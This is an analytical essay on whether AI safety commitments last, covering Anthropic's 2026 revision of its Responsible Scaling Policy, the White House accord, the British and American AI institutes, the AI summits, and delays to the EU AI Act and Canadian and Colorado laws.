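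Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives three reasons for changing the earlier policy. First, Anthropic's models could now pass most quick biology tests, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Second, governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to put some of the strictest safeguards in place alone, such as protecting a model from the best state hackers.

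Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The argument depends on how rivals and governments would respond to a pause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, with 2 percentage points coming from Anthropic's models and 8 from everyone else's. A pause would remove the 2 points, so it would make the world safer unless it raised the others' risk by more than a quarter, perhaps because they could no longer learn from Anthropic's safety research. Even if their risk rose to 10.4 points, a one-in-ten chance of alarming governments into adopting rules that cut it to 4 would bring the expected total down to about 9.8%. Anthropic's announcement gives no estimate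 of either effect.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and supported the change, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy. He says earlier versions specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and made future cooperation between companies and governments harder. He credits the company with admitting the change before it had to act on the old promise. In a second post, he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time.

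Both sides are partly right. Anthropic had the right to amend its policy, but it had presented the pause as the policy's main feature. The change doesn't clearly count as drift either, since Dario Amodei ran the company when it promised the pause and still runs it. But someone who joined Anthropic because of that promise has lost the commitment they relied on.

### What replaced the pause

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong case that its model is safe. The other is when every competitor near the same level has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. Both promises apply only to models that can automate AI research, which Anthropic defines as replacing all its researchers at a competitive cost or helping to double the rate of AI progress. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other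 cases.

Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February. In July 2026 it added that the threshold would not be met if AI sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much. This is a reasonable way to measure acceleration, but it means the company that would have to delay also decides what triggers the delay.

In place of the pause, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals "rather than being hard commitments". It also promised to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, shows that it was still producing these reports six months after the rewrite. By April the company had met two of the roadmap's goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met a third on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. For that goal, it built an automated system to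 find ways around its biological weapons safeguards, and judged the system's results at least as good as those of outsiders rewarded for finding such flaws.

This is a good start, but Anthropic chooses goals it thinks it can achieve and grades its own progress, so meeting them is weak evidence of whether it would accept a long delay while a rival released a better model. A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request external reviews of the risk reports and must approve the reviewers, which strengthens one outside check. But Anthropic has weakened an internal check. It used to share the full reports with all staff with regular clearance, and since July it has only been required to share them with 200 staff.

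Part of the original policy has also passed into law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that policies like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Those laws require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, a much weaker commitment than a promise to pause.

### Evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026 Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to hosting them whether or not its rivals did. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Amodei returned to the subject in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed principles for legislation and described Anthropic's voluntary steps towards them. He wrote that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a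 model when something looks wrong.

The promise to host evaluators is only weeks old, so it is too early to judge. It should be easier to keep than a promise to pause, and also easier to check if the companies say who the evaluators are and when they started. Its value will depend on what evaluators can see and publish, and on who can dismiss them. Anthropic's rules for reviewing its risk reports are a possible standard. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they can publish any concerns except for confidential details.

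On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". President Biden had obtained earlier voluntary commitments from AI companies in July 2023, and Anthropic said that autumn that it was still keeping them. Such an accord can be signed quickly, but a later president may have little interest in reminding companies of promises they made to an earlier one.

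### The British and American institutes

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. *Our Research Agenda*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, says that the institute exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and that it is the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security. The institute tests models before and after release and shares the results with developers and officials.

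The British institute grew out of a taskforce that began with £100 million. It is part of a government department and has no statute of its own, so ministers can change its priorities without asking Parliament. In February 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on crime and national security and would not work on bias or free speech. The institute kept its research on AI escaping human control, so its safety work changed less than the new name suggests. Ministers had said they would give the institute a legal basis, but a government update on AI in September 2026 listed no bill on the most advanced systems.

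The American institute started with much less money, about $10 million from Congress in 2024. President Biden's government set it up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop tests and standards for advanced AI. It relied on companies to give it access voluntarily. In the summer of 2024 Altman said OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the institute early access to its next major model.

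Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. That June his commerce secretary renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and criticised the use of national security as an excuse for regulation. The centre stayed in the same agency and continued to test models for security risks, but its job now included helping American companies compete. It would not count as a closed agency by Lewis's definition, because it kept its location and some of its functions. Whether it has drifted depends on how much its founders would have minded the new emphasis.

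### The summits

The British government held the first international AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and called it the AI Safety Summit. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. Sixteen companies promised there to publish safety policies and, in extreme cases, not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below their own limits, though no government can enforce the promise. Anthropic was one of the sixteen, so its 2026 policy change also raises doubts about what the Seoul promise now requires.

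France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said there that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. India called its summit in February 2026 the AI Impact Summit, and economic development was prominent on the agenda.

The AI summits have continued, though they have largely turned away from the purpose of the first one, held at Bletchley. Later hosts might defend this as a lesson learned, since most countries have more immediate concerns about AI than extinction. But nobody had shown that the dangers described at Bletchley had gone away. The international scientific report on AI safety that governments commissioned there has kept closer to the summit's purpose, and new editions were still coming out in 2026.

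### Laws that came late or not at all

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing whom to hire or lend to, require developers to manage risks, keep records and let people oversee the system. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the higher limit applies to large companies.

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amending law took effect six days earlier. It postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and gave makers of products such as medical devices until 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The European Commission's main explanation was that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. The lack of standards was a real problem, but the delay also gave companies that disliked the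 rules more time to fight them.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. The delay did not affect these duties, which are the most relevant to catastrophic risk.

Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy. The act would have required companies to reduce the risks of high-impact AI systems and set penalties for those that did not. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and had the parliamentary session ended. Its failure shows that a commitment that takes years to become law can fail because of a political crisis unrelated to AI.

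### Does the form of a promise decide how long it lasts?

Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) argue in *Between Niti and Nyaya* that "the form of an instrument decides how long a protection lasts". The claim is a small part of a study of AI policy in North Carolina, and it rests on American, European and Canadian examples. They conclude that officials can create rights quickly but that these are easy to revoke, while rights in statutes take longer to establish but last. They found an exception in officials' orders to keep records of government AI, which had lasted across administrations.

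The table adds the company promises and the British institute to their cases. It leaves out the Canadian bill, which never became law and so cannot show how long a law lasts.

| Commitment | Form | What happened | Fits the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | Company announcement | Disbanded after 10 months | Yes |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Company policy | Dropped after 29 months | Yes |
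| US agencies telling people about AI and letting them opt out | Government memo, 2024 | Removed in April 2025 | Yes |
| US agencies listing the AI they use | Executive order, 2020 | Still required | Unclear, because Congress also made it law |
| Canadian rules on automated government decisions | Official directive, 2019 | Still in force | No, so far |
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a ministry | Open after three years, under a new name | No, so far |
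| EU duties for high-risk AI | Statute, 2024 | Postponed before they began | Partly |
| Colorado's AI Act | Statute, 2024 | Replaced in May 2026 before it began | No |

Colorado is the clearest exception. Its legislature passed one of the first broad American laws on AI, delayed it, and then replaced it before it took effect. The new law is due to start in January 2027. It still gives people notice, a way to correct errors and human review, but they cannot sue under it themselves.

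Comparing promises within the same document is a better test, because they all have the same form. When the US government replaced its 2024 memo on agencies' use of AI, it kept human oversight and the right to appeal but removed the duties to tell people about AI and to let them opt out. Anthropic likewise kept its level 3 safeguards, which it says it could introduce at a reasonable cost, but dropped its promise to pause. Form cannot explain why some promises were kept and others dropped. In Anthropic's case, a likely explanation is that pausing would hurt the company more than keeping the safeguards, since it could lose its place among the leading companies.

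Another comparison fits the claim better. The federal duty to notify people was in a memo and lasted about a year, whereas Colorado's lawmakers kept their state's notice requirement in the new statute. But Colorado's politics also differ, and legislators are more likely to pass a statute for a protection that already has wide support. Coloradans have not yet received notices under either the old statute or the new one.

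The form of a commitment affects who has to agree to a change and how much warning others get. Anthropic's chief executive and the official responsible for its policy can propose a change, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company can publish the new version on the day it takes effect. The European delay took about eight months from proposal to law and needed the agreement of the European Parliament and national governments, so opponents had time to object. A statute therefore makes a promise harder to withdraw, but these cases don't show that form decides whether a promise is kept.

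Three years of evidence cannot show that any of these commitments will last for decades. In the earlier example of sturdy and fragile programmes, one that has survived three years is only 1.15 times as likely to be sturdy as fragile, and it would have to survive about fifty years to be ten times as likely. An early loss is much stronger evidence, because a fragile programme is almost ten times as likely as a sturdy one to end within three years.
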